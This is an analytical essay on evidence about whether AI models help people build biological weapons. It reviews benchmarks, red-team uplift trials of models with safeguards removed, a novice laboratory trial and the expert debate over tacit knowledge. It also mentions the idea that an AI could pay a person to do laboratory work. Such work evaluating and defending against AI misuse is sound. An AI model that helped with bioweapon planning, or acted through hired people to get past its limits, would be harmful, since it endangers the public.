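The most serious accusation against the field came in 2023 from a pseudonymous critic worried about a ban on open models, which anyone can download and run. The critic followed every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from GovAI, where Righetti works. The paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

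The critic looked for evidence on whether a chatbot offered anything people could not easily find elsewhere, and whether a lack of information was what stopped attackers. None of the citations supplied it. Some led to AI companies' statements about tests whose data outsiders could not see. Sandbrink's paper was suitably cautious but contained no experiment. The only experiment on the question was *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (Soice and colleagues, 2023).

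Soice and colleagues asked three groups of students without graduate training in science to question several chatbots about how someone might cause a pandemic, and reported the chatbots' answers. They had no control group using only a search engine, so their result is nearly impossible to interpret. Suppose 60% of chatbot users find some piece of information. The chatbot has helped a great deal if only 10% of people with a search engine find it, but has added nothing if 60% do.

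Another paper, *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models…* (2023), appeared while the critic was writing. Gopal and colleagues had people with college- to graduate-level knowledge of biology use two versions of an open model, one without its safeguards, and recorded how much relevant information the participants obtained. Again, nobody tried the task with a search engine alone.

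SecureBio staff worked on both papers. The critic traced grants from Open Philanthropy to SecureBio (about $1.4 million by then), Sandbrink ($77,000) and GovAI (at least $5 million). The critic suggested that the funder may have sincerely wanted an answer and the researchers made an unfortunate mistake, or that it may have wanted scientific-looking papers for policy writers to cite. Apart from Anthropic's unpublished data, the critic found no study in the chain that could have concluded that open models were safe.

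Some of the researchers who were criticized conceded a good deal. One of Gopal's co-authors agreed that a search-engine control, which the team had discussed and decided against, would have made the study much more rigorous. The co-author also accepted that the paper did not show that existing open models significantly raised the risk for non-experts, and said the team had revised the text to emphasize future models more. The co-author still expected those models to be dangerous, because an LLM, unlike a textbook, can act as a cheap expert tutor. A co-author of the GovAI paper also thought the criticism of its biological sources was valid.

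The critic also admitted giving too little attention to the difference between current and future models. A footnote in the GovAI paper had made clear that it was not claiming that existing models were already too risky. Other readers pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded research arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk, which counts against the theory that it pays for only one answer.

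The critic was right about the control groups, as anyone who reads the two papers can confirm. The accusation about the funder's motives is much weaker, because the critic had only a pattern of grants and no evidence of what Open Philanthropy asked for or knew.

### How money could bias a field

Money can affect who works on a subject, which questions they study and what they report. People who say an expert has been bought usually mean the last of these, that the expert distorted a result. Among experts on AI and biological risk, there is less evidence of that than of the other two effects.

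By choosing whom to pay, a funder can change what the public hears from experts without changing any expert's mind. Suppose that 30 of 100 biologists think AI poses a serious biological risk and 70 do not. A funder pays 20 of the worried ones and five of the others to work on the subject full time. A journalist who phones these specialists will find that 80% are worried, compared with 30% of all the biologists, even though everyone answers honestly. The specialists may well be right, since they have spent longer on the question, but the journalist should not assume that their views are representative of biologists.

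Funding probably skews the field of AI biosecurity toward people who already take the risk seriously. Coefficient Giving pays for fellowships and career changes, and people who think the risk is trivial are unlikely to apply. Most fields have this problem to some degree, but it is worse where one funder pays for so many of the jobs.

Coefficient Giving publishes the questions it wants to fund. In its 2026 call, it asked for tests "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action if they trigger". One example was a "rule-in" evaluation of whether AI can help experts with novel pathogens. In a rule-in evaluation, a positive result would be strong evidence of danger. The question is sensible, but a negative result would be weaker evidence that a model is safe, so a series of these tests will tend to produce either alarm or uncertainty.

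Some of the other examples could easily produce reassuring answers, such as a study of whether access to particular datasets limits what biological AI models can do. None of them would measure how much restrictions on AI burden legitimate biologists. The funder also offered to pay for advocacy, and suggested an investigative series at a reputable news outlet. If it funds both the researchers and the journalists who report on them, readers may mistake the coverage for independent confirmation.

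Leaving out a control group falls somewhere between choosing a question and distorting a result. Nobody has shown that the researchers who did this misreported what they saw, but they chose a design that could not have shown that the chatbots added nothing. Something similar has happened in medicine on a larger scale. Lundh and colleagues' *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017) pooled earlier comparisons of drug and device studies and found that company-sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often than others. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap, so part of it may come from decisions such as what to compare a drug with. There are too few AI biosecurity trials to repeat this analysis.

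### Who paid for the reassuring results?

Grantees have published results that make the risk look smaller, which they would seldom do if funders were suppressing unwelcome findings. In January 2024 RAND, which had been receiving Open Philanthropy's biosecurity money since the previous year, reported no statistically significant difference in viability between hypothetical attacks that teams planned with LLMs and those planned without them. Sceptics have quoted the result ever since. In its 2026 call, Coefficient Giving also cited recent studies of novices as a model for new research, presumably including the Active Site laboratory trial, in which AI had only a weak effect.

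OpenAI published a trial in 2024 that found gains too small to be statistically significant. The company had paid to test its own product, and the result suited its interests. But the trial had a control group that used only the internet, which makes its result more credible than those of the two alarming 2023 papers, regardless of who paid for them.

Sceptics have employers too. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the 2024 review that called the existing studies speculative, had a lead author who worked for the research arm of Cohere, an AI company that lets people download some of its models. Cohere stands to lose if governments restrict open models. It may also attract researchers who already favour openness and may prefer to look for flaws in the case for restrictions. But the review mainly criticised other people's published methods, so readers can check its criticisms without trusting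 Cohere, and several of its co-authors worked elsewhere.

The financial interests of biotechnology firms are harder to identify. Patrick Boyle, who sat on a National Academies committee on AI and biosecurity, is chief scientific officer of Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers cells for other companies. Strict controls on biological AI models could raise Ginkgo's costs, but the company has also sold biosecurity services, and fear of outbreaks increases demand for those. Readers can't infer Boyle's opinion from who pays him, and his job has taught him a lot about how hard it is to make engineered organisms work.

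Anonymous sceptics are the hardest to assess. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* (2026) is a guest post by an unnamed biologist, in a newsletter issue sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. The sponsor may have had no say in the content, but readers can't find out whether the biologist works for a firm that would gain from looser restrictions, or has any experience with dangerous viruses. The 2023 critic did not use a real name either, but that matters less because the argument about control groups did not depend on who made it.

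## What do the studies they cite measure?

In the simplest studies, called benchmarks, an AI model answers written questions and no person takes part. In others, people write a plan or a protocol (a set of laboratory instructions) and specialists grade it. In a very few, people go into a laboratory and try to get an experiment to work. Studies closer to real work take more time and money, so specialists can cite many benchmarks but only one large laboratory trial.

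### Benchmarks

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio released in April 2025, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Each question lists several statements, usually 4 to 10. To get a question right, a person or model must select all the true statements and none of the false ones.

To compare the models with experts, SecureBio asked about three dozen virologists to take parts of the test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues. The virologists averaged 22%, while the latest models score between 55% and 61%.

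The claim that AI "outperformed 94% of virologists" comes from this comparison and refers to o3, a model that OpenAI released in the same month as the test. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, explains that the virologists were answering questions in their own specialities. The 94% is the share of virologists who scored lower than o3, about 34 of the three dozen, not the share of questions o3 got right. Even the latest models get about four in ten questions wrong.

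The scoring rule also makes the experts look worse than they are. Suppose every question had five statements, and an expert judged each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The expert's chance of getting a whole question right would be

0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22

A model that judged 90% of the statements correctly would score 0.90⁵, or about 59%. That is nearly three times the expert's score, although the expert also judged most statements correctly. Real questions vary in length and their statements are related, so the true figures will differ. The rule has some justification, since one wrong choice can ruin an experiment, but a scientist can often notice a mistake and try again, or ask a colleague.

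A low expert average also raises doubts about the official answers. Virologists helped write the questions, and if other virologists seldom give the full official answer, some of those answers may be matters of opinion. Donoughe, who helped build the test, has said that scientists overestimate how much they agree.

Most other public benchmarks have stopped being useful for comparing new models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models mostly scored below experts in early 2023, then quickly approached perfect scores on most tests, with the Virology Capabilities Test an exception at the time. Low scores were reassuring because a model that could not answer basic questions was unlikely to help anyone much. High scores are less informative because they don't show whether a person could use the model to accomplish anything.

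Newer benchmarks are designed to resemble daily laboratory work more closely. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw data from routine experiments, including the ambiguous results that scientists leave out of published papers. These tasks should test a model's ability as a laboratory assistant better than a quiz does, but they still test the model without a person using it.

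### The planning exercises of 2024

RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) was the first well-known study with a proper comparison group. In its main experiment, 12 teams of three planned a hypothetical attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two LLMs. Specialists then graded how viable the plans were.

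As the previous section noted, RAND found no statistically significant difference, meaning that any difference could have been due to chance. With only four teams in each condition, an effect would have had to be very large to be significant. Plans in every condition also scored poorly, and a small benefit is harder to detect when every team is far from a workable plan. The teams used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to answer.

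OpenAI's larger trial, published the same month, had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that would answer dangerous questions. Graders marked the written answers out of 10.

| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Biologists | Students |
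|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. The biologists appeared to gain more than the students, the opposite of what people who worry about novices would predict, but with about 25 people in each condition, the difference could easily be chance.

These two trials were the best evidence available when Aidan Peppin and colleagues published *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* in December 2024. The paper's 13 authors came from Cohere and other institutions, including Stanford, MIT, Princeton, Cambridge and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They concluded from the available literature that the LLMs and biological models of the time did not pose an immediate risk, and they called for more rigorous ways to find out whether future models would.

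That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, but anyone who quotes it now to describe current AI is relying on a review that predates the Virology Capabilities Test and all the trials in the rest of this section. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is a company's opinion of its own model, but it goes further than OpenAI's September 2024 safety report on its o1 models, which said they could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat and rated the risk "medium". The review's complaints about weak methods are less dated, though the best of the later studies answer some of them.

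### Anthropic's trials

In 2025 Anthropic ran a planning trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The groups with Claude did notably better, though one unusually able person can shift the average in groups this small. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial's design and lists no such trial for six other companies. OpenAI was one of the six, presumably because its 2024 trial tested an older model.

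Anthropic has since tested people with more training. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports the company's tests of the model, covers two biological uplift trials. The participants were biologists with doctorate-level training but no expertise in weapons. They had to produce a virology protocol in one trial and a plan in a catastrophic scenario in the other.

*Section 2*, an online summary of the card, reports that participants in the virology trial who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Nobody produced a complete protocol. *CB Threat Models*, a companion page, reports that graders in the scenario trial found no plan that had both benefited a lot from the model and could credibly be carried out.

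With only three averages, the fall from 6.6 to 4.3 is weak evidence of rapid progress. Participants using Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6, so either the newer model was worse at this task or a difference of one failure can arise by chance. The figures also compare models with one another, so they do not measure uplift. In its earlier trial with Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that participants using the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet.

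These results support a narrower claim than either side usually makes. The models helped trained biologists write better protocols, but graders judged that the protocols would still have failed. The graders had to work on paper because nobody should carry out such a plan to see whether it works. Laboratory trials avoid this problem by using harmless tasks that need similar skills.

### Novices at a computer

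The two studies of novices from February 2026 seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, reported that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. In Active Site's laboratory trial, slightly fewer people finished the work with LLMs than without.

Zhang's team tested two groups of novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between having LLMs and having only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding tasks, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those with LLMs could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

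The figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so they were right about three and a half times as often with LLMs. That is still a large gain, but even with LLMs they were wrong more than four times in five.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with LLMs, while the experts scored 22.2%. If each question has five statements, as in the example above, the novices would have judged about 55% of statements correctly with the internet alone, barely better than chance, and about 77% with LLMs. Novices with LLMs also scored higher than the experts on a test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%) but lower on one about molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%).

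On many of the tests, the LLMs scored higher alone than when novices used them, so a participant who pasted in the question and copied out the answer would often have done better than one who thought about it. The study therefore measured how well people passed on what the models knew, and it does not show that the novices had become as good as virologists. The result is still useful, since a malicious person could copy an answer too, but copying works only when the task requires nothing beyond the answer.

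One result supports this reading. On a long virology problem, novices with LLMs did no better than those without, scoring 53% against 58%. Zhang's team had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that the LLMs would have helped mostly by finding it. The team also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

Most of the written answers came from the ten people in the non-scientific group, too few to represent novices in general. Some participants had experience testing LLMs or writing prompts for them, so they may have got more out of the models than an ordinary beginner would. But the models' higher scores suggest that better users could have gained more.

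### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues at Active Site, reports the largest public trial of LLMs in a laboratory. The few earlier trials were short or had at most ten participants.

In the summer of 2025, Hong's team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading LLMs of the time, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before learning which group they were in. The participants then came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

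The participants received safety training but no other instructions. They had to work out how to pass five tasks with low-risk materials, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. Three of the tasks were the core of the trial because together they represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was how many people passed all three.

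| Task | With LLMs | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The figures for single tasks come from Active Site's own summary. In the bottom row, 5.2% is 4 people out of 77 and 6.6% is 5 out of 76.

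Zhang's and Hong's teams used mostly the same models, so better models in one study cannot explain why their results conflict. The studies measured different things. Zhang's novices needed a correct answer, while Hong's had to recognise a correct answer among wrong ones, find the right materials, carry out the work by hand and notice when it had failed, all for three tasks. Chan and colleagues also conclude that uplift may be much greater for analysis on a computer than for physical work.

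The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, presumably because a video shows what a technique looks like. Between weeks two and eight, LLM users came to think the models were helping them less, while people without LLMs became more confident that the models would have helped. Heavier use of LLMs did not predict success at keeping cells alive, the only task with enough successes to check.

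### What four against five can show

The trial does not prove that LLMs fail to help novices, mainly because so few people finished in either group, but people often cite it as proof.

The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to pass all three core tasks. That would have been about 14 people and 31 people, a difference that a trial of this size would probably detect. Instead, five people in the internet group and four in the LLM group passed all three. If two more people in the LLM group had passed, that group would have been ahead.

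The usual test for a benefit gave a P value of 0.759, which means that if LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this good for the LLM group about three times in four. The trial therefore gives no evidence of a benefit on the main measure. Whether it is evidence against a benefit depends on how likely the trial was to detect one.

Statisticians call that probability "power." Hong's team calculated it after the trial, using the low completion rate they saw. The trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect if LLMs had doubled the odds of finishing, and about a 75% chance if LLMs had tripled them.

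The confidence interval is more informative than the P value. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The team had planned for a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.15, which is inside that interval.

The trial looks more informative in percentage points. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the true difference between about 10 points in favour of the internet and 7 points in favour of LLMs, which excludes the planned gain of 21.6 points. So mid-2025 models did not turn a large share of these novices into people who could complete the work in eight weeks, although they may have doubled the small number who could. Which of these matters more depends on how many people would try, which the trial did not measure.

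Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which uses more of the data. They estimated that LLMs make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, and put the chance of some benefit at about 85%. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but it deserves less weight than a preregistered result because the team devised the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

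LLM users also got further through the tasks. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the paper tracks (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17). The steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four. A few extra people getting started would therefore put the LLM group ahead at many steps. A separate analysis of progress through each task gave probabilities of a benefit between 81% and 96%, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

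The clearest gain was in keeping cells alive, which LLM users achieved about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with LLMs passed, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. The team tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a chance result somewhat more likely. The result is still evidence against the claim that LLMs cannot help with tacit knowledge, because specialists had expected this task to depend on it heavily.

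The trial also gives evidence that the steps in the risk chain are not independent, which matters when multiplying their probabilities. Only people who had kept their cells alive could try to produce the virus. If success at producing the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the LLM group would have passed all three core tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the same people tended to succeed at all three. The evidence is limited because very few people passed them all.

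The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped pay for the trial. A small effect suits its members, and several of them also advised on the design. But the team registered its main measure in advance and kept its analysts from knowing who had used LLMs until the analysis plan was final. The team lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the sessions had ended, but before anyone could see which group that would help. The funders are therefore unlikely to have influenced the result, and the small number of participants who finished is a much bigger problem.

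### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

The models' mistakes may explain the result as much as the novices' lack of tacit knowledge does, though many sceptics took it to show that the need for such knowledge is a barrier to novices. Joe Torres, who led the trial, told Hindustan Times that the LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, tested this idea by examining the participants' conversations with the LLMs and their laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on assembling DNA, the task at which the LLM group did slightly worse. Before any lab work, participants had to make some choices that needed only a computer. The original paper counted 56 of the 77 LLM users as getting the materials right, but many of them had asked for several options,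 and the notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

By the new count, only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Of those, 12 (41%) passed, compared with 21% of the original 56. Much of the failure that had looked like clumsiness was therefore due to flawed plans.

The 41% probably overestimates what better advice would achieve. People who chose correctly despite bad advice may have been more careful, knowledgeable or skilled at lab work than the others. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the others would have failed in the lab even with better advice.

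They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. If so, a new trial might well find more uplift. But this evidence comes from questioning the models, so it is another benchmark, though an unusually relevant one. SecureBio also has a stake in the argument, having long maintained that people overrate tacit knowledge. Still, the reanalysis shows that the 2025 result does not measure tacit knowledge alone. As models improve, bad advice will stop holding people back, but a lack of practical skill may still do so.

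### The trials nobody has run

As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with newer models. The newest model participants could use for more than a few days was GPT-5, which became available about two weeks before the trial ended. The result therefore applies to models that are more than a year old.

There also appears to be no published controlled trial of trained biologists using LLMs in a laboratory. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is the more important gap because AI would make experts dangerous before novices. That is plausible, since experts can spot bad advice and already have the manual skills. But the prediction is untested, and the number of potential attackers matters as well as their ability.

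Righetti, one of the Active Site trial's two senior authors, argues in a post for METR that careful trials are too slow for companies' release schedules. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. He proposes running large trials about twice a year to check what the benchmarks mean, and using benchmarks for each release in between. He admits that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it cannot do for a model that people have already downloaded.

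Righetti thinks finding people who can run such a trial is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Models can become too good for a benchmark within months, which makes the trial look like even better value. He was advertising jobs at Active Site in the same post, so he had a reason to make more trials sound affordable, but the costs are specific enough for a funder to check.

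He also wants researchers to start designing trials with experts now. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and if the task is new research, there are no known correct results to grade it against. Such research would also need closer supervision, because participants could discover something dangerous.

Righetti does not think a trial should overrule all other evidence. The result of his own trial surprised most of those who had tried to forecast it, and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But he warns that a trial can understate what a model makes possible, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it. In his trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although the models could have analyzed photographs of failed experiments. Real users would also have more than eight weeks, and other companies might build tools that make the models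 easier to use.

His last lesson is that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Good safeguards take months to develop, and early versions block too many legitimate questions. That advice would make sense even to someone who thinks the next trial will find nothing, provided the safeguards don't hinder ordinary biology.

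## Why do experts disagree about how much AI matters?

The Active Site trial showed how far beginners got in eight weeks, but not whether a lack of practical skill would still stop them if they had better advice and more time. Specialists argued about how much practical skill matters long before chatbots existed. Some of their disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from answering different questions.

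### The case from past weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, deputy director of the biodefence programme at George Mason University, has made the best-known case that skill and organisation are the main barrier. She trained as an economist, and economists study tacit knowledge because a company can lose a lot of money when an experienced employee leaves without training a successor. She draws on interviews for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* with technicians and managers as well as scientists.

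In an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how slowly even experts learned bioweapons work. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union staffed Vektor with leading virologists from nearby Novosibirsk. They had never worked on weapons, and it took them about five years to learn how, even with experienced weapons scientists teaching them. The Americans had no such teachers when they started, and veterans of their programme told her it took about two decades before they felt they knew the organisms well enough.

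Written instructions were not enough either. Soviet scientists in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory still took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took three more years of testing.

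The Stepnogorsk case comes from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. She is its only author, so the same argument in the book, the podcast and the journal represents one specialist's view.

She thinks secrecy makes the problem worse. Leaders of a secret programme keep its members apart, so a person with a problem may never meet the colleague who could solve it. They also promote people they trust over people who know the subject. A dentist ran one of the facilities in South Africa's programme. Iraq's scientists had specialised in the wrong fields. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons, but the members involved knew almost no relevant biology. By her count, only the United States and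 the Soviet Union have succeeded, and their success was limited.

This is strong evidence that money and published science are not enough, but weaker evidence about what a competent group could do. Righetti, who interviewed her for the podcast, suggested that past groups might have been badly run. She replied that any secret group has a reason to prefer loyalty to competence. That is plausible, but nearly all the groups that failed were both secretive and short of expertise, so we cannot tell from their history which mattered more.

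Her list of obstacles also includes mass production, storage and dispersal, which matter most for a military weapon and may matter less for a contagious disease. But smallpox is contagious, and the Soviet factory that was supposed to produce it also failed until its designers came to help.

### A warning that keeps coming back

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the term "de-skilling" narrative for the belief that new technology removes the need for expertise. She traces it to the 1980s, when American intelligence officials were saying that biological weapons were easy to make. People have since made similar claims about DNA synthesis, synthetic biology, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI.

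She blames a habit of thinking about biological weapons as if they were nuclear ones. A country cannot build a nuclear bomb without rare material and specialised equipment, so officials watch for those. Equipment for biology is sold openly, so officials conclude that biological weapons must be easy to make. The United States no longer has a biological weapons programme, so it has no current weapons scientists to correct them. Even the veterans she interviewed tended to say at first that terrorists could make them. When she asked them to go through each stage in detail, they decided it would be much harder than they had thought.

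This history is a good reason to doubt anyone who says a new tool will suddenly make biological weapons easy to make. But it cannot show that AI will make little difference. The lack of attacks may mean the work is still hard, or that few people want to do it. Technology has also made some biology easier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) points out that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home, though that is a long way from making a weapon.

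AI also differs from CRISPR in that a beginner can ask it what went wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a beginner cannot tell whether its advice is any good. The novices in the Active Site trial often couldn't, but this will matter less if the advice is nearly always right.

### Can people write the skill down?

Brent and McKelvey, by contrast, argue that people can put into words much of the knowledge that specialists call tacit, and that LLMs can therefore supply it. They asked three models from 2024 for guidance on making a known virus and judged the answers accurate. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

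Their conversations support a narrower conclusion, because Brent is a molecular biologist who knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the novices in the Active Site trial still got a lot of bad advice, even though they used newer models. An expert's conversation with a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to what a beginner would get from it.

Brent and McKelvey also use an analogy from outside biology, a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. The case is good evidence that a determined person can learn difficult laboratory work without an expert teacher. But it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and it doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed.

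Biology is also probably harder than chemistry. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says chemicals are more stable than living organisms, which can behave differently when the water, air or handler changes. Skill with one organism may not help much with another. So the analogy shows that a lack of training is not an absolute barrier, but it does not help estimate how high the barrier is in biology.

One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's stories, from physics, supports both sides. Soviet scientists reported such good measurements of sapphire crystals that Western physicists suspected them of making up the results. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and showed his colleagues there how to make the measurements. The trick was to grease a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. Anyone could have written that down in a sentence, as Brent and McKelvey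 would expect. But the British scientists still needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results, as she would expect.

Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, try to narrow the dispute by separating basic laboratory skills from expert judgement. They estimate that a beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a protocol reliably and spot common problems in weeks to months. They say that learning to diagnose a failure nobody has documented takes years, and they accept that this is a real barrier for novices.

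The Active Site trial supports them on the simplest skills, since most of its novices learned to measure tiny volumes of liquid. Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, which argues that AI can help only so much for now, uses the same skill to show how much biologists learn by hand. She says students sometimes need more than 50 attempts, which may well be true, but 50 attempts need not take long.

Jia and colleagues therefore agree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that some skills take years to learn, but they disagree about whether an attacker would need them. Jia and colleagues say the simplest route to causing harm requires only basic skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says making a weapon always means adapting instructions to local conditions and requires several kinds of expertise that no single person has. SecureBio could not prove its claim in public without describing the route, which would be irresponsible,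 so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence.

Repeating the trial with newer models would provide some evidence. If novices received good advice and still failed at the bench, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case would be stronger. If most of them succeeded, it would be hard to keep calling hands-on skill the main barrier. The repeat would not test her claims about organisation, because the trial did not require participants to form a team, find a laboratory or hide from the police.

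### Eight experts in 2026

In 2026, journalists usually divide the experts they quote into the worried and the less worried. Four of the best-known names on each side are below, with the less worried first.

| Expert | Field | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Drew Endy | Synthetic biology, Stanford | Today's chatbots add relatively little risk, but models built for biology may change that |
| François Belloux | Biology of infectious disease, University College London | Biological weapons are a poor choice for someone who wants to kill, with or without AI |
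| Jason Kelly | Bioengineering, head of Ginkgo Bioworks | GPT-5 could not take over a laboratory, because the staff refused its requests |
| David Bellamy | AI research, Institute of Foundation Models | AI speeds up the search for information, but materials, equipment and skill are the real obstacle |
| David Relman | Microbiology and immunology, Stanford | Alarmed by an exchange with a chatbot that he has not published |
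| Kevin Esvelt | Evolutionary engineering, MIT | AI cannot yet produce a civilisation-threatening weapon, but future models probably could |
| Steph Guerra | Molecular biology, RAND | Governments should build several layers of defence before anyone proves that AI can do this |
| Olivia Scharfman | Policy, Institute for Progress (a think tank) | An AI could pay a person to do the laboratory work |

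Several of these statements come from second-hand reports. Endy gave his view to the *New York Times*, and the Greek site enikos.gr summarised the newspaper's analysis in September 2026. The remarks by Belloux, Kelly, Bellamy and Scharfman come from El Destape, an Argentine news site that does not give their original source. It published them in Spanish, so their exact original wording is uncertain.

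The economics writer Noah Smith quotes at length from a post by Esvelt in Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity*. Guerra's article, *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. El Destape reports that she wants tighter controls on sales of synthetic DNA and better surveillance for new diseases, but omits that she wants these defences in place before the danger becomes undeniable. Evidence that AI cannot yet do much would therefore not refute her.

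MIT Technology Review's *The specter of AI-enabled bioweapons is a wake-up call for biotech* reported in September 2026 that a fair number of scientists thought existing safeguards were enough.

### What can today's models do?

Endy and Esvelt are on opposite sides of the table, but they mostly agree about how much AI affects biological risk now. Endy thinks models such as Claude have had a relatively limited effect on the risk, and Esvelt writes that "AI isn't there yet".

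Esvelt does contradict Bellamy. He says an LLM combined knowledge from separate parts of biology and told him about a kind of biological weapon he had not known was possible. If so, the LLM did more than speed up a search. Esvelt understandably has not described the idea, so other biologists cannot judge whether it would work.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably be unimpressed by an AI-generated design until someone had made it work. She said much the same about a well-known experiment in which researchers turned a drug-design system to harmful purposes and it proposed a list of 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The researchers had not made any of the molecules, so they did not know which ones anyone could make. This is a fair objection to calling the list a weapon, but a less persuasive reason not to worry, because good ideas are useful to people who already have the skills to test them.

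She also disagrees with Brent and McKelvey about what models can do for beginners. They think existing models can already guide a motivated user, while she thinks a beginner would not notice the critical errors. The Active Site trial mostly supports her view for the models of mid-2025.

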